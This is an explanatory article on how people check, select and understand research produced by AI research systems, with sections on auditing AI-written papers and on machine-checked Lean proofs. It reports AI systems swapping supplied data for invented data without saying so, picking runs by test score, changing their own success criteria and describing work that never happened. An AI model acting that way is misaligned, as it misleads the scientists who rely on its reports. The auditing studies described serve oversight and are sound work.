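# Human oversight of research done by AI: checking, selecting and understanding machine-made science

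## What people do to keep science in check, and how an AI carries out a study

Human oversight of AI-made research is the work people do to keep scientific results reliable and usable when software has carried out the study. The software is usually an AI research system, a program built on large language models (the technology behind chatbots) that carries out several steps of a study, from the idea to the written paper, with little human input. Systems that produce whole papers have existed since 2024. Most of them do research on machine learning because experiments in that field are computer programs and need no laboratory.

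Human oversight of science is much older than AI, and no single body is in charge of it. People oversee science by checking whether results are right, selecting which ones deserve attention, working out why they hold, and choosing which questions to ask.

### The four functions in an ordinary study

Suppose a doctoral student suspects that a popular way of training image classifiers makes them worse at recognising rare birds. She and her supervisor choose that question over a dozen others, partly because the same weakness would matter for rare diseases. She writes the code, runs experiments for months, discards some of them and writes a paper. Because her name is on it, she has to be able to justify her decisions, such as leaving the third dataset out of the final version. Reviewers check the paper for mistakes. A conference decides whether to select it, and colleagues select it again when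 they cite it or bring it to a reading group. Then someone in a hospital laboratory learns from it why the training method fails on rare classes, and uses that explanation to fix a classifier unrelated to birds.

That last step is easy to overlook because no one certifies or counts it. But in *The AI Scientist*, a lesson from their online course, the biologist Carl Bergstrom and the information scientist Jevin West argue that it is the purpose of research, whose value lies in the human understanding it creates rather than in the papers themselves. They also insist that anyone who uses a language model must check its output and take responsibility for it. They cite a 2024 paper on the surgical care of infants whose summary contains a chatbot's apology for having no access to patient data. Evidently no author, reviewer or editor had read the passage. The journal did retract the paper, but over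 patient consent. Most publishers refuse to list an AI as an author, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A New Conference Presented Scientific Papers Written and Reviewed by A.I.*, so a person must still be named as the author.

### Peer review, preprints and posts

In peer review, other researchers assess a paper before a journal or conference accepts it. An editor or committee sends the manuscript to a few people, usually unpaid, who work on similar problems. They write reports and recommend acceptance or rejection. At computer science conferences, a senior reviewer then weighs the reports in a "meta-review". Scientific journals go back to 1665, but many made outside review routine only in the second half of the twentieth century. Reviewers mostly read the paper and seldom rerun the code, so they judge the written account more than the work itself. They also often disagree. In 2021 NeurIPS,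 a leading machine learning conference, sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. According to figures from that experiment in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

A preprint is a paper that its authors make public before peer review. Physicists had long mailed each other drafts before 1991, when Paul Ginsparg opened the server now called arXiv. Other fields have since copied the model. Moderators check that a submission is on topic and has the form of a scientific paper, but not whether it is right. Readers get new work within days, but they have to check it themselves or rely on the authors' reputations.

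Nobody can read everything on such a server, and social media now does part of the sorting. An author posts a link with a graph and a short summary, colleagues share it, and the platform's ranking software determines who else sees it. Some sites, such as alphaXiv, exist only for discussing preprints. A widely shared post is decent evidence that a result interested people, but no evidence that any of them checked it or opened the paper.

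### How the AI Scientist makes a paper

The AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI built with university partners, is one of the best-documented AI research systems. The first version came out in 2024. Its claimed cost was about $15 a paper, and people had to supply starting code for each topic. Bergstrom and West dismissed it as hype and noted that it misreported the methods of its own experiments. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) introduced the second version, which writes its own starting code. Lu and colleagues described both versions in *Nature* in March 2026.

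In the second version, a person types in a broad topic, and a language model generates proposals, each with a title, a hypothesis and a plan for experiments. The system then queries Semantic Scholar, a search engine for papers, to check whether someone has already done the work, and refines the proposals based on the results.

Next a model writes the code for an experiment and the system runs it at once. If the program crashes, the system stores the error message and marks the attempt "buggy". If it runs, the system draws graphs and a model that can read images criticises them. The system also marks the attempt "buggy" if a graph lacks a legend. "Non-buggy" therefore means only that the program ran to the end and the graphs looked fine. The program may still not test the hypothesis, and Lu and colleagues list wrong implementations of the main idea among the system's common failures.

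From there the system builds a tree of attempts, running several at a time, each of which repairs or refines an earlier one. The search has four stages: building a working prototype, tuning settings, running the main experiments, and running ablations, which remove one component to see what it contributed. The last two stages stop only when the computing budget runs out. A language model guides the search, favouring attempts with good performance numbers and clear graphs, and at the end of each stage a model picks one attempt as the starting point for the next. The system repeats the selected experiments from different random starting points so that the paper can report averages and how much the results vary.

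A model then drafts the manuscript in the conference's format and revises it, while the image-reading model compares each figure with its caption. Finally, the Automated Reviewer writes five reviews of the finished PDF and merges them into one verdict. The process takes several hours, and sometimes more than 15.

Every step leaves files behind, and very little of what is in them reaches the paper.

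| Step | What a person could inspect | What a reader of the paper normally does not see |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | The topic prompt and the full list of proposals | The proposals that lost |
| Literature search | The queries and what they returned | Relevant work that the queries missed |
| Code | Every script, with its error messages | How closely the script follows the method section |
| Many runs | Results, running time and graphs for each attempt | The number of attempts, including the failures |
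| Choice of runs | The model's assessments at each stage | Why a branch went no further |
| Manuscript | The stored results and the drafts | Places where the text departs from the results |
| Automated review | The five reviews and the merged verdict | The scores of papers that the team held back |

The system has one advantage over a human laboratory, which is that it can keep its whole tree of experiments on disk, whereas a student's abandoned experiments may survive only in her memory. In principle that makes a better research record (the code, data, logs and discarded runs behind a paper), but someone still has to read it.

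### The paper that passed peer review

In early 2025 the team submitted papers by the second version of the AI Scientist for human review at a workshop at ICLR, a conference of the same rank as NeurIPS. The workshop, called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", collects negative results and instructive failures. Workshops are side events for preliminary work and have lower standards for acceptance. This one accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference that year. The organisers and ICLR's leadership agreed to the experiment, and a university ethics board approved it. Three of the 43 papers under review came from the AI Scientist. Reviewers knew that some submissions might be machine-made but not which ones, and they could decline to review such papers.

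One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of ten, above the workshop's average threshold for acceptance. The other two fell short. The successful paper reported that a training penalty meant to help a neural network recombine things it had learned did not work. The team withdrew the paper after the reviews, as they had promised, so it never appeared in the workshop's record. It also never went through a meta-review, and Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) acknowledges that the organisers could in theory still have rejected it. The organisers told the team they would in all likelihood have accepted it.

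People did a good deal of selecting for the papers that Sakana AI describes as generated "end-to-end by AI, without any modifications from humans", though that description seems accurate for the code and the text. According to Yamada and colleagues, the system first produced about twenty ideas from the workshop's theme, then about twenty more after the team changed the instructions to get more applied ones. People picked three of these ideas. The system carried out each one several times, and people read the resulting manuscripts and submitted the best one for each idea. Lu and colleagues add that one criterion was whether the code correctly implemented the idea, so people were checking the work as well as selecting it.

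The team compares this filtering to a professor deciding which student's work is ready to go out, and points out that the machine would have written the same three papers without it, only among many others. That is fair, but a professor making that decision is exercising the judgement in question. The experiment also doesn't give a success rate. Yamada and colleagues say they wanted to know whether the system could get at least one paper through, not how often it would. They established only that the system can write a paper that workshop reviewers would accept, provided that experts choose what to send, which is a narrower result than the headlines suggested.

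Outsiders were lukewarm. Jodi Schneider, an information scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, said in Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn't ready* that a mediocre graduate student could also get one paper in three into a venue that accepts 70%. The team judged none of the three papers good enough for the main conference. When they read the accepted paper's code, they found, among other things, that about 57% of the data overlapped between training and testing, a flaw that neither of the two published reviews mentions.

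The price caught people's attention. Jeff Clune of the University of British Columbia, a senior member of the team, put it at around $140 a paper, with up to 15 hours of working time. Schneider estimated that a student might need a semester to produce a first accepted workshop paper. If Clune's figure covers a single run, the accepted paper cost more, because the discarded runs also cost money. Three members of the team also read and validated many generated papers to choose the submissions, and a faster machine would not reduce the time that such expert reading takes.

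### What systems of late 2026 add

Other systems soon followed the AI Scientist. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026) reports that Carl, a system from the Autoscience Institute, got three of four papers past blind reviewers in 2025, with varying amounts of human help. In *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025), Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues at the University of Tokyo gave their system a published paper with its code and told it to improve on the method, much as a supervisor would with a new student. An AI reviewer gave the resulting papers an average score of 5.75, against 2.75 for papers from the AI Scientist's second version. The narrower task, which a person had chosen, seems to have helped.

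ScientistTwo, from Google Cloud, works on the same principle at a much larger scale. According to the September 2026 abstract, a human expert supplies a problem, and the system reproduces the best existing methods, invents a new one, tests it and writes the paper. Nam, Yoon and colleagues claim in *ScientistTwo* that it beat the published human result on 86 of 107 problems. In an audit, they also reran the code to confirm each reported number, compared the written method with the program, and looked up all 1,814 references and found none that were invented. That is probably more checking than most human papers get. Still, the developers are reporting on their own system, and AI reviewers gave the ratings that place its papers above the average accepted conference paper.

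The largest trial so far ran on alphaXiv from August to November 2026. Thirty-five laboratories chose themes, models and budgets, and their AI agents (programs that pursue a goal over many steps on their own) chose the hypotheses, ran the experiments and published 936 studies with code and data. The agents also criticised one another's plans and publicly withdrew mistaken claims, and one laboratory launched a journal with agents as editors and reviewers. *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), published on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports a blind comparison of 202 of these studies with similar human preprints. The agents' work scored higher on experimental rigour (9.02 to 7.00) and slightly lower on novelty (7.05 to 7.45), but both judges were AI systems, so the exact scores deserve little weight.

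A different count, by the organisers, gives a much wider gap in originality. According to Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work*, 89% of the human papers introduced a new method, concept or problem setting, compared with 20% of the agents' papers. When important criticisms led to a rerun of the code and data, the main conclusion flipped in 77 of 156 cases, according to Báo Mới's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* (2026). The trial covered only research that runs on computers, the laboratories themselves reported how far people had intervened, and the write-up has not yet been peer reviewed.

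The agents now do some of the checking and selecting that people did in the 2025 workshop experiment. People still set the themes, and they had to go through the 936 studies afterwards to decide which ones mattered. Clune told Scientific American that he expects AI to become far better at science than people are, and imagines humans reduced to curators. Curators would still select studies, but it is unclear whether they would also understand them.

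### Correct, selected and used, but not understood

The philosopher Emanuele Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, sets two conditions for human control over a piece of science. The first, "tracking", holds when the work meets the standards that scientists in the field accept. The second, "tracing", holds when at least one scientist can explain, in the field's own terms, how the outcome came about. His example is PCR, the standard laboratory method for copying DNA. Biologists can confirm that each step meets current benchmarks and explain how the steps led to the final product. Both conditions can be met to varying degrees.

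An audit like the one for ScientistTwo helps with tracking. It can show that a number is reproducible and that the references exist, even if no one understands why the new method beats the old one.

Some processes may be impossible for people to trace. Ratti takes up Paul Humphreys's notion of essential epistemic opacity, which applies when human nature prevents a person from knowing all the steps that matter. The inside of a large neural network may well be opaque in this way. The AI Scientist's scripts and logs are not, since a patient programmer could read them, but there is a risk that nobody will.

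The reviews of the workshop paper show that reviewers can recommend a paper they have not fully understood. Two reviewers voted to accept it. One gave a confidence of 2, which on the conference's form means that the reviewer quite likely did not understand central parts of the paper. The other was more confident, but described the penalty as acting on the network's hidden states, its running memory of the input. The code applied the penalty to the embeddings, the numerical codes for the input symbols. Yamada and colleagues had already flagged that the paper's wording invited this misreading.

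In that case, people were at least involved. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) describes an environment in which agents submit papers to a shared archive, a reviewer agent accepts or rejects them, and later agents read, cite and build on the accepted ones. A result in such an archive can be correct, be selected over others, and support a dozen later papers without any person having understood why it holds.

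## Auditing AI-written papers: what the text shows and what the logs show

An audit examines whether a paper's claims match what was done. The auditor can work from the paper alone, as most reviewers do, or from the research record as well. This choice affects which flaws the auditor can find. For example, the AI Scientist's developers noticed the overlapping data in its workshop paper when they read the code. A reviewer with doubts about a paper can write to a human author, but once an AI research system has finished its run, there are usually only files to consult.

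Ziming Luo, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Nihar Shah have made the most direct measurement of what those files add, in a study first released in 2025 and published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026. They tested Agent Laboratory and the second version of the AI Scientist, two open-source systems that go from literature search to finished report. Both systems worked on a puzzle the team had invented, deciding whether a string of coloured shapes obeys a hidden rule. Inventing the puzzle let the team control how hard each dataset was and how well an honest method could do.

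### Four flaws that a finished paper can hide

A machine learning study normally divides its data into three parts. The program learns from the training set, and the researchers tune it on the validation set. They use the test set once, at the end, to see how the program does on new examples. Luo and colleagues looked for four ways a study can end up with a misleading final number.

The first is the choice of favourable benchmarks, the standard datasets on which researchers compare methods. A paper that reports 95% accuracy on four benchmarks reads the same whether its author chose them because they were representative or because they were the easiest of twenty. In the 2025 tests, the team offered each system 20 datasets at five levels of difficulty and told it to pick four and justify the choice, so a reader would see the four datasets and the reason for them but not the other sixteen. Agent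 Laboratory took the first four on the list, whatever the order, in 82% of the 945 runs that made a choice. The AI Scientist spread its choices evenly until the team added the best known score for each dataset. The share of its choices from the easiest level then rose from 18% to 47%.

Data leakage occurs when information from the test set gets into training. The sentence "We trained on 20,000 examples and tested on 10,000" can be true even if the two sets overlap. To catch leakage, Luo and colleagues gave wrong labels to a random 20% or 30% of the test examples, so a properly tested method should not score noticeably above 80% or 70%. They found no leakage of the kind they had defined, but five of the AI Scientist's 20 runs exceeded these limits, three with perfect scores. The code showed that the system had replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or with data it had made up, and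 some of the finished papers did not mention the change. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of its runs, and neither paper disclosed it.

Misuse of metrics is harder to establish, since many tasks have several reasonable measures of success. Luo and colleagues defined two equally valid ones, weighted by shape and by colour, and arranged the wrong labels so that results looked worse on one than on the other. If a paper reports only one, its reader cannot know that the other existed. Agent Laboratory followed the order of the instructions. When the shape measure came first, it used only that one in all 20 runs, including the ten in which that measure was the less flattering. The AI Scientist used both measures in roughly half of its runs, and in most of the others it substituted something else, such as its training loss. The team found no evidence of deliberate cherry-picking, though nobody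 could explain the systems' choices.

The worst results concerned reporting the best of many runs. Suppose a system tries 20 variants of a method, none better than the original, and their test scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one percentage point. On average, the best of the 20 scores will be almost two points above the true value. If a paper reports only this variant, the improvement it shows is due to chance, even though every number in the paper is correct.

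To test for this, the team took sets of five finished experiments, ranked from best to worst on training, validation and test scores alike, and recorded which one each system chose to carry forward. Then they reversed only the test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score. A system that ignored the test set, as it should at this stage, would have kept choosing as before. The AI Scientist had picked the top experiment 82% of the time and never the bottom one. After the reversal, it picked the bottom one, which now had the best test score, 49% of the time. Agent Laboratory's rate of picking the bottom one rose from 1% to 10%.

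Miyai and colleagues object that this work covers only early systems, without modern coding agents. That's fair, but one stage of their own Jr. AI Scientist could have the same problem. It keeps modifying its method, for up to 50 rounds, until the results beat those of the paper it started from. If the score that ends the search comes from the test data, some of the gain will be luck, and to judge how much, a reader needs to know how many rounds were run.

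### The audit experiment

Luo and colleagues then measured how well a language model acting as auditor could find the four flaws. They tested no human auditors. In the 2025 version, the model was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

For each flaw, the team assembled 200 projects from the two systems, half with the flaw and half without, and labelled them by hand. Leakage and misuse of metrics were too rare in the systems' own output, so the team planted them. To create a leak, for example, they rewrote the code so that the training set included the test set, and edited the logs to match. In the first condition, the auditor received the task description, rules for spotting the flaw, and the paper. In the second, it also received the logs and the code. In both, it had to answer yes or no and explain its answer.

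Half of the projects were flawed, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites the published result of 53.7% accuracy from the manuscript alone and 81.5% with the research record. The 2025 version reported 51.4% and 74.0%, and broke the results down by flaw. The record helped most with leakage, where accuracy rose from 45.5% to 80%. When the flaw was reporting the best of many runs, the auditor caught 67% of flawed projects with the record and 32% without it. Benchmark choice remained hard to audit even with the record, and the auditor wrongly flagged 42% of the sound projects, perhaps because whether a benchmark suits a question is partly a matter of judgement.

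Luo and colleagues describe planting leaks by changing the code and the logs, but they don't mention changing the papers. If they left the papers as they were, no reader could have done better than chance on those projects from the text alone. That doesn't make the result wrong, because a real leak can also leave no trace in the text, but it does make the 45.5% text-only figure a poor measure of Gemini's skill as a reader. The auditor also had an advantage over a conference reviewer because it knew which flaw to look for. The experiment didn't test how an experienced human would do under either condition. The researchers recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code with every AI-generated manuscript.

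Records also help in checking papers written by people. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), expert scientists assessed reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals, including some reviews written by language models. One AI reviewer read the code behind a brain-imaging paper that reported 1,000 random repetitions of a validation test. According to the expert's assessment, the code ran 68 fixed splits, one for each brain region, a discrepancy no one could have found from the manuscript alone. The code also used seven predictors, although the methods section described nine.

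### What these error rates would mean for a thousand papers

Suppose a conference receives 1,000 AI-written papers and 300 of them contain one of the four flaws. Assume for now that the auditor is equally accurate on flawed and sound papers. Working from the text alone, it is wrong 46.3% of the time, so it misses 139 of the 300 flawed papers and wrongly flags 324 of the 700 sound ones. With the research record, it is wrong 18.5% of the time, so it misses 56 flawed papers and wrongly flags 130 sound ones.

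The assumption that auditors are equally accurate on flawed and sound projects is only approximately true. In the 2025 version, the text-only auditor caught 47% of flawed projects and wrongly flagged 44.3% of sound ones. An auditor with the record caught 78.3% and wrongly flagged 30%.

| Auditor | Flawed papers missed (of 300) | Sound papers wrongly flagged (of 700) | Share of flags that are correct |
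|---|---|---|---|
| Text only, 53.7% accurate on both kinds | 139 | 324 | 33% |
| With records, 81.5% accurate on both kinds | 56 | 130 | 65% |
| Text only, error rates of the 2025 version | 159 | 310 | 31% |
| With records, error rates of the 2025 version | 65 | 210 | 53% |

The last column matters most to whoever has to act on the flags. If the organisers flagged papers at random, 30% of the flags would be correct. An auditor that reads only the text does about as well. When the auditor has the record, between half and two thirds of its flags are correct, which makes them worth following up but not reliable enough to justify rejecting a paper.

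At the 2025 error rates, the auditor with records raises about 445 flags. An expert who needed half a day to settle each one would need about 220 working days. If fewer papers were flawed, a larger share of the flags would be wrong. With only 50 flawed papers among the 1,000, the same auditor would find 39 of them and wrongly flag 285 sound papers, so only about one flag in eight would be correct. No one knows what share of the papers AI systems now produce are flawed, and it surely differs from one system to another.

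### What people have found in AI-written papers

The faults in early AI-written papers were easy to find. In 2025 Joeran Beel, Min-Yen Kan and Moritz Baumgart evaluated the first version of the AI Scientist. According to Liu and colleagues' summary of the study, five of the twelve experiments that the system proposed failed because of coding errors, and four of the seven resulting manuscripts contained wrong or invented numbers. The system also presented established techniques as new. Some of the papers had unfinished sections and missing figures, which any reader would notice. These findings are now dated, because the systems and the models inside them have changed a great deal.

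The largest body of human judgement concerns FARS (Fully Automated Research System), which the company Analemma ran in public in early 2026. The team suggested nine topics and let the system choose its own questions. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *FARS* that it wrote 166 papers on 67 topics in AI. The team kept the weak papers and negative results as well as the successes, so the collection is more informative than the AI Scientist's three hand-picked workshop papers and closer to what such a system typically produces.

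Fifty-five volunteers wrote 282 reviews of 140 of the papers in March and April 2026, or about two per paper. They gave each paper an overall rating and separate scores for soundness, presentation and contribution. They also stated how confident they were, checked for integrity problems and declared whether a language model had helped them. Tang and colleagues conclude from the reviews that quality varied a great deal and that some papers were strong. Reviewers repeatedly complained of narrow experiments, weak methods and breaches of research integrity. The team also lists the faithfulness of the writing among the things that still limit how far anyone can rely on the results. The panel was not fully independent, since two of the reviewers are also listed as co-authors on the FARS paper. However, the verdict is less favourable than a developer might have wanted, which makes it more credible.

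The team behind Jr. AI Scientist was unusually well placed to check the system's papers for invented content. Miyai was an author of two of the three papers that the system set out to improve, so the team knew the subject thoroughly. An AI reviewer gave the system's papers good scores, but the team's own reading and reviews from Agents4Science, a conference for AI-driven research, found limitations serious enough that Miyai and colleagues warned against using such systems directly.

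Their risk report, which went through review at the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, lists several problems they met during development. A system can raise its review scores without doing better science. It has trouble citing the right work and interpreting its own results. It can also describe things that never happened, which is the problem audits are meant to catch. The team found such descriptions hard to detect even though they had access to every file.

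Another paper at Agents4Science did pass correctness checks and an audit of its code, according to *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, an account by the developers of the system that produced it. They say it was a borderline case at a conference that accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions. The system had set out to test whether a method for detecting chatbots' false statements could also detect jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get a model to ignore its safety training. The method failed, and the system switched to investigating why. Human scientists often do this, and there is nothing wrong with it as long as the paper discloses it. But an auditor needs dated logs to establish whether the question or the result came first, because the final code doesn't record the order.

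How often a system cuts corners also depends on how much pressure to do so its task creates. SciIntegrity-Bench, a 2026 set of tests by Zonglin Yang, Xingtong Liu and Xinyan Xu, puts AI research systems in constructed dilemmas of research integrity. Liu and colleagues report that 34.2% of 231 runs ended in failure or flawed output. Every situation was a trap, so this figure does not estimate how often ordinary AI-written papers are unsound. It does support the concern that a system may put finishing a plausible paper ahead of establishing that the conclusions follow from the work.

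### Where the research record falls short

Everything so far assumes that the record is true. In an AI research system, the software that runs the experiments usually also writes the account of them. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can add experiments nobody asked for, change its own criteria for success, or declare success on incomplete results. Such departures are hard to detect afterwards because the agent controls both the work and the report. FARS therefore divides the duties, though within a single system. A separate program hands out one task at a time, a second agent compares each plan with the original proposal, and fixed checks test whether the output is complete.

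*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) tested an auditing tool that traces every number in a report back to a results file and a log. The tool flagged all 49 reports that disagreed with their own files, but none of the 25 in which the report, the results file and the log all contained the same false result. A language model that read the same material flagged 23 of those 25, and its objection was sound in 21 cases. Detecting a consistent falsehood therefore requires checking whether the number makes sense, and the model that did this also makes mistakes. Experiments have no equivalent of a machine-checked proof, in which a computer verifies every step.

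The choice of auditor affects what an audit finds. Dong also had models audit scientific programs, and used scientists' numerical tests to determine which programs were wrong. A model from a different company, reading each program eight times, flagged about 73% of the faulty programs and 36% of the correct ones. The model that had written the programs flagged about 26% and 18%. The two auditors differed in more than which company made them, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of self-auditing, but it gives little support for letting a system audit itself. The wording of the task also made a large difference. The outside model had flagged 69% of the correct programs before Dong rewrote the instructions to focus on a single step of each problem.

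Some of those apparent false alarms may have been correct. In the parts of the study that dealt with reports and datasets, Dong read every flag on a supposedly clean item and found that the auditor had picked up real defects in the test material. The same could be true of the 30% of sound projects that Gemini flagged for Luo and colleagues. If so, their auditor was better than its score, but someone would have to review the flags to find out.

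Audits also differ in what they compare, so a clean result can mean little. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) describes an audit that compared a generated report with its source code, settings, reported metrics, figures and reference files, and found no substantive mismatch. The reference check confirmed that each file existed and that the text cited it, but did not assess whether the cited work supported the sentence citing it. The audit was not meant to replace a claim-by-claim check.

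Rerunning the study would settle many of these doubts, but it is not always possible. The AI Scientist wrote its code with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic was retiring in August 2025, so Luo and colleagues had to replace it with a model from OpenAI. An auditor can still rerun the scripts that the old model wrote, but nobody outside Anthropic can rerun the model to see whether it would write them again, or how many bad ones it would write first.

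Cost is another obstacle. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) reviews work in which an AI agent checked some papers by reading training logs that the authors had supplied, without repeating the training. In another study it covers, agents that couldn't reproduce a result because materials were missing sometimes returned the number printed in the paper, so the audit compared the paper with itself.

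More detailed logs are becoming available. *OpenDiscoveryTrace* is a public collection of 558 complete records of AI agents working on 124 scientific tasks. Each step has nine fields, including the model's thoughts, errors and confidence. This detail should help an auditor distinguish a method from a lucky guess. But the thoughts and confidence are the model's own account, and its stated reason for dropping an experiment may not be the actual cause.

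All of this concerns research done on computers, where the log can record nearly the whole experiment. FARS accepts only projects whose experiments run automatically, without human annotation. In a biology laboratory, a log can show that a robot dispensed five microlitres of a reagent at 14:02, but not that the reagent had been out of the freezer all weekend, unless someone noticed and recorded it. An auditor of such a study would need samples, instruments and probably a visit, so we can't assume that the gain Luo and colleagues measured would apply there.

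Volume is another problem. Pal and Mueller (2026), in *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)*, put the FARS run at a little over 417 hours, which works out at one paper every two and a half hours. The volunteers took 22 days to review the papers, longer than the system took to write them, and 26 papers still went without a review. These were ordinary reviews, and reading the code and logs behind each paper would have taken much longer.

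### Watching many studies at once

AI Scientist Mission Control is meant to help people handle the volume of AI-written papers. Pal and Mueller, at Stony Brook University, display a whole collection as linked charts and let a person decide where to look, rather than trying to verify individual papers. They tried this on the first 103 papers from FARS.

One chart places papers with similar content close together and colours them by review score. Others show how topics come and go, which research areas score well, and which weaknesses tend to occur together. Pal and Mueller had a language model extract the weaknesses from written reviews, then checked and standardised the list by hand. The last chart plots each paper's novelty against its "impact", so that a researcher can start with papers that score high on both. In the scenario Pal and Mueller describe, a researcher looks first at the spread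 of scores, then at the recurring weaknesses, and ends up with a short list of papers to read properly.

The idea is sensible because some patterns only appear across a hundred papers. Neglecting baselines in one study may be justified, but a system that neglects them in forty has a consistent flaw. But the charts rely on weak measures. The scores and reviews came from PaperReview.ai, an automated reviewing service. "Impact" is that service's score, and "novelty" measures how rare a paper's keywords are within the collection, so unusual wording counts as much as a new idea.

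Pal and Mueller also found that low-scoring papers drew more complaints about weak comparisons, missing related work and poor statistics. They suggest that rigour, more than novelty, separates good AI-written papers from bad ones. But the same automated service wrote the complaints and gave the scores, so the pattern may only reflect how that service judges papers.

About three quarters of the 103 papers scored between 5 and 6. Pal and Mueller call that range acceptable and interpret the result as a sign of consistent quality. The human volunteers, who reviewed a larger, overlapping set of FARS papers, reported wide variation and integrity problems. The two sets of reviews used different forms, so the contrast is only suggestive. AI reviewers have also given passing scores to papers whose experiments never took place, so ranking papers by such scores could lead people to skip the ones they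 most need to read.

Pal and Mueller acknowledge most of this. They write that errors in the papers and in the automated reviews may compound, and that the tool should support expert judgement, not replace it. They would like to add experiment logs in a later version. The current version uses papers, reviews and scores, so its charts would not show the flaws that Luo and colleagues could find only in the record. Domain experts have not yet formally evaluated the tool, and there is no evidence so far that people using it find more flawed papers, or find them sooner, than people reading a random sample.

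## Machine-checked proofs: what a computer can certify and what it cannot

Mathematics is the one field in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The usual tool is Lean, a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs. Mathematicians call writing proofs this way formalisation, or autoformalisation when an AI does it. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (Cook, 2026) describes it as "excruciatingly tedious" until very recently. Few research papers came with a formal proof until 2026, when OpenAI began publishing them alongside AI-written papers on famous open problems. The Lean check is now mathematicians' main reason for believing some results that they are still struggling to follow.

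### How Lean checks a proof

Suppose someone wants to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. She first has to define "even". In Lean she can write that a number n is even if there is a number k with n = k + k. Then she states the theorem:

```
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = k + k
theorem even_add (a b : Nat) : IsEven a → IsEven b → IsEven (a + b)
```

The proof comes last. If a = k + k and b = j + j, then a + b = (k + j) + (k + j), so k + j is the number the definition requires. She can find the proof herself, use one of Lean's search programs or ask an AI. In each case Lean expands the proof into elementary steps and passes them to its kernel, a small program that checks each step against fixed rules of logic and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow.

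For a proof to be trusted as valid, only the kernel, the program that checks it, has to be correct. If an AI makes a mistake in a proof, the kernel rejects it. The kernel could also have a bug, so its developers keep it small and other programmers have written independent versions of it.

An author can cheat in two ways, both easy to detect. The keyword `sorry` tells Lean to skip a proof, which is useful while drafting. An author can also add an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof, and if that axiom is the theorem itself, the "proof" takes one line. The command `#print axioms` lists everything a proof assumes. For example, uda-lab's *Leray–Hopf weak existence in Lean*, a formalisation of older results about fluids, reports that the command returns only Lean's three standard axioms and no `sorry`. Its description also lists what the theorems do not establish, which is good practice.

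So a reader who only wants to know whether a theorem is true can skip the proof, even if it is a million lines long. She runs the checker, looks at the list of axioms, and reads the theorem's statement and every definition it depends on. In the even numbers example, the statement and definitions take up two lines. A theorem about fluids also depends on definitions of derivatives, integrals and smooth functions. Most of these come from Mathlib, a shared library that many mathematicians have read and used, but she has to read the rest herself.

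### How a wrong definition gets through

If the definition above had said n = k instead of n = k + k, every number would count as even. The theorem would still be true and Lean would accept a proof of it, but it would no longer be about even numbers.

Real cases are harder to spot. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives an example that uses Mathlib's function `sInf`, which returns the smallest member of a set of natural numbers, or 0 if the set is empty. The example defines a number as the smallest n for which the equation x₁ + x₂ − n = 0 has no solution in natural numbers, then states a trivial identity about it. No such number exists, because the equation always has a solution (x₁ = n and x₂ = 0). Lean accepts the file anyway because `sInf` returns 0, and a reader who didn't know this convention would see nothing wrong.

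The names used in a formal proof can also mislead. In July 2025 Washburn (2025), in *New Member*, asked a Lean forum for comments on a claimed proof about Yang–Mills theory, the subject of another famous open problem. He described 9,250 lines of code with no `sorry` and no extra axioms. The final theorem asserted that something exists with the property `is_pure_su3_ym`. A physicist would take that name to mean a particular version of Yang–Mills theory, but Lean uses only the definition behind it. The code started from constants in a framework Washburn had developed himself, so a reader would have had to study that framework before learning anything about physics from the theorem.

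Large companies have run into the same problem. In spring 2026 Meta announced that its AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing 45,000 verified declarations and about 500,000 lines of code. Bastounis and colleagues quote several Lean users who examined the results. One looked at a book in which Meta claimed to have formalised 56% of the target statements, and could not find one without a fatal error. Another looked at the algebraic geometry folder and concluded that the system had proved what was already in Mathlib and failed on everything else. These are forum posts, not a systematic audit, but the complaint was about what the statements meant, which the kernel doesn't test. Meta had also checked the meaning, but mainly with other AI systems.

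### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and engineers use them to design aircraft. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for an answer to whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, as one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that an unreleased model had found that it can. In the model's example, the fluid starts at rest and a smooth force acts on it. A vortex then shrinks and speeds up, and its speed grows without limit in a finite time, although its energy stays finite.

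About 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem at once and reached a proof 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first of them. GPT-6 Astra, the company's best released model, then took another 17 hours to write and verify a version in Lean. OpenAI published the Lean code with a 166-page paper and did not claim the prize.

The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* treats the code as the most important part of the release because anyone can run the check without taking the company's word for the mathematics. Scientific American reported that the Lean certificate "all but guarantees its correctness", and Quanta Magazine reported that it gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

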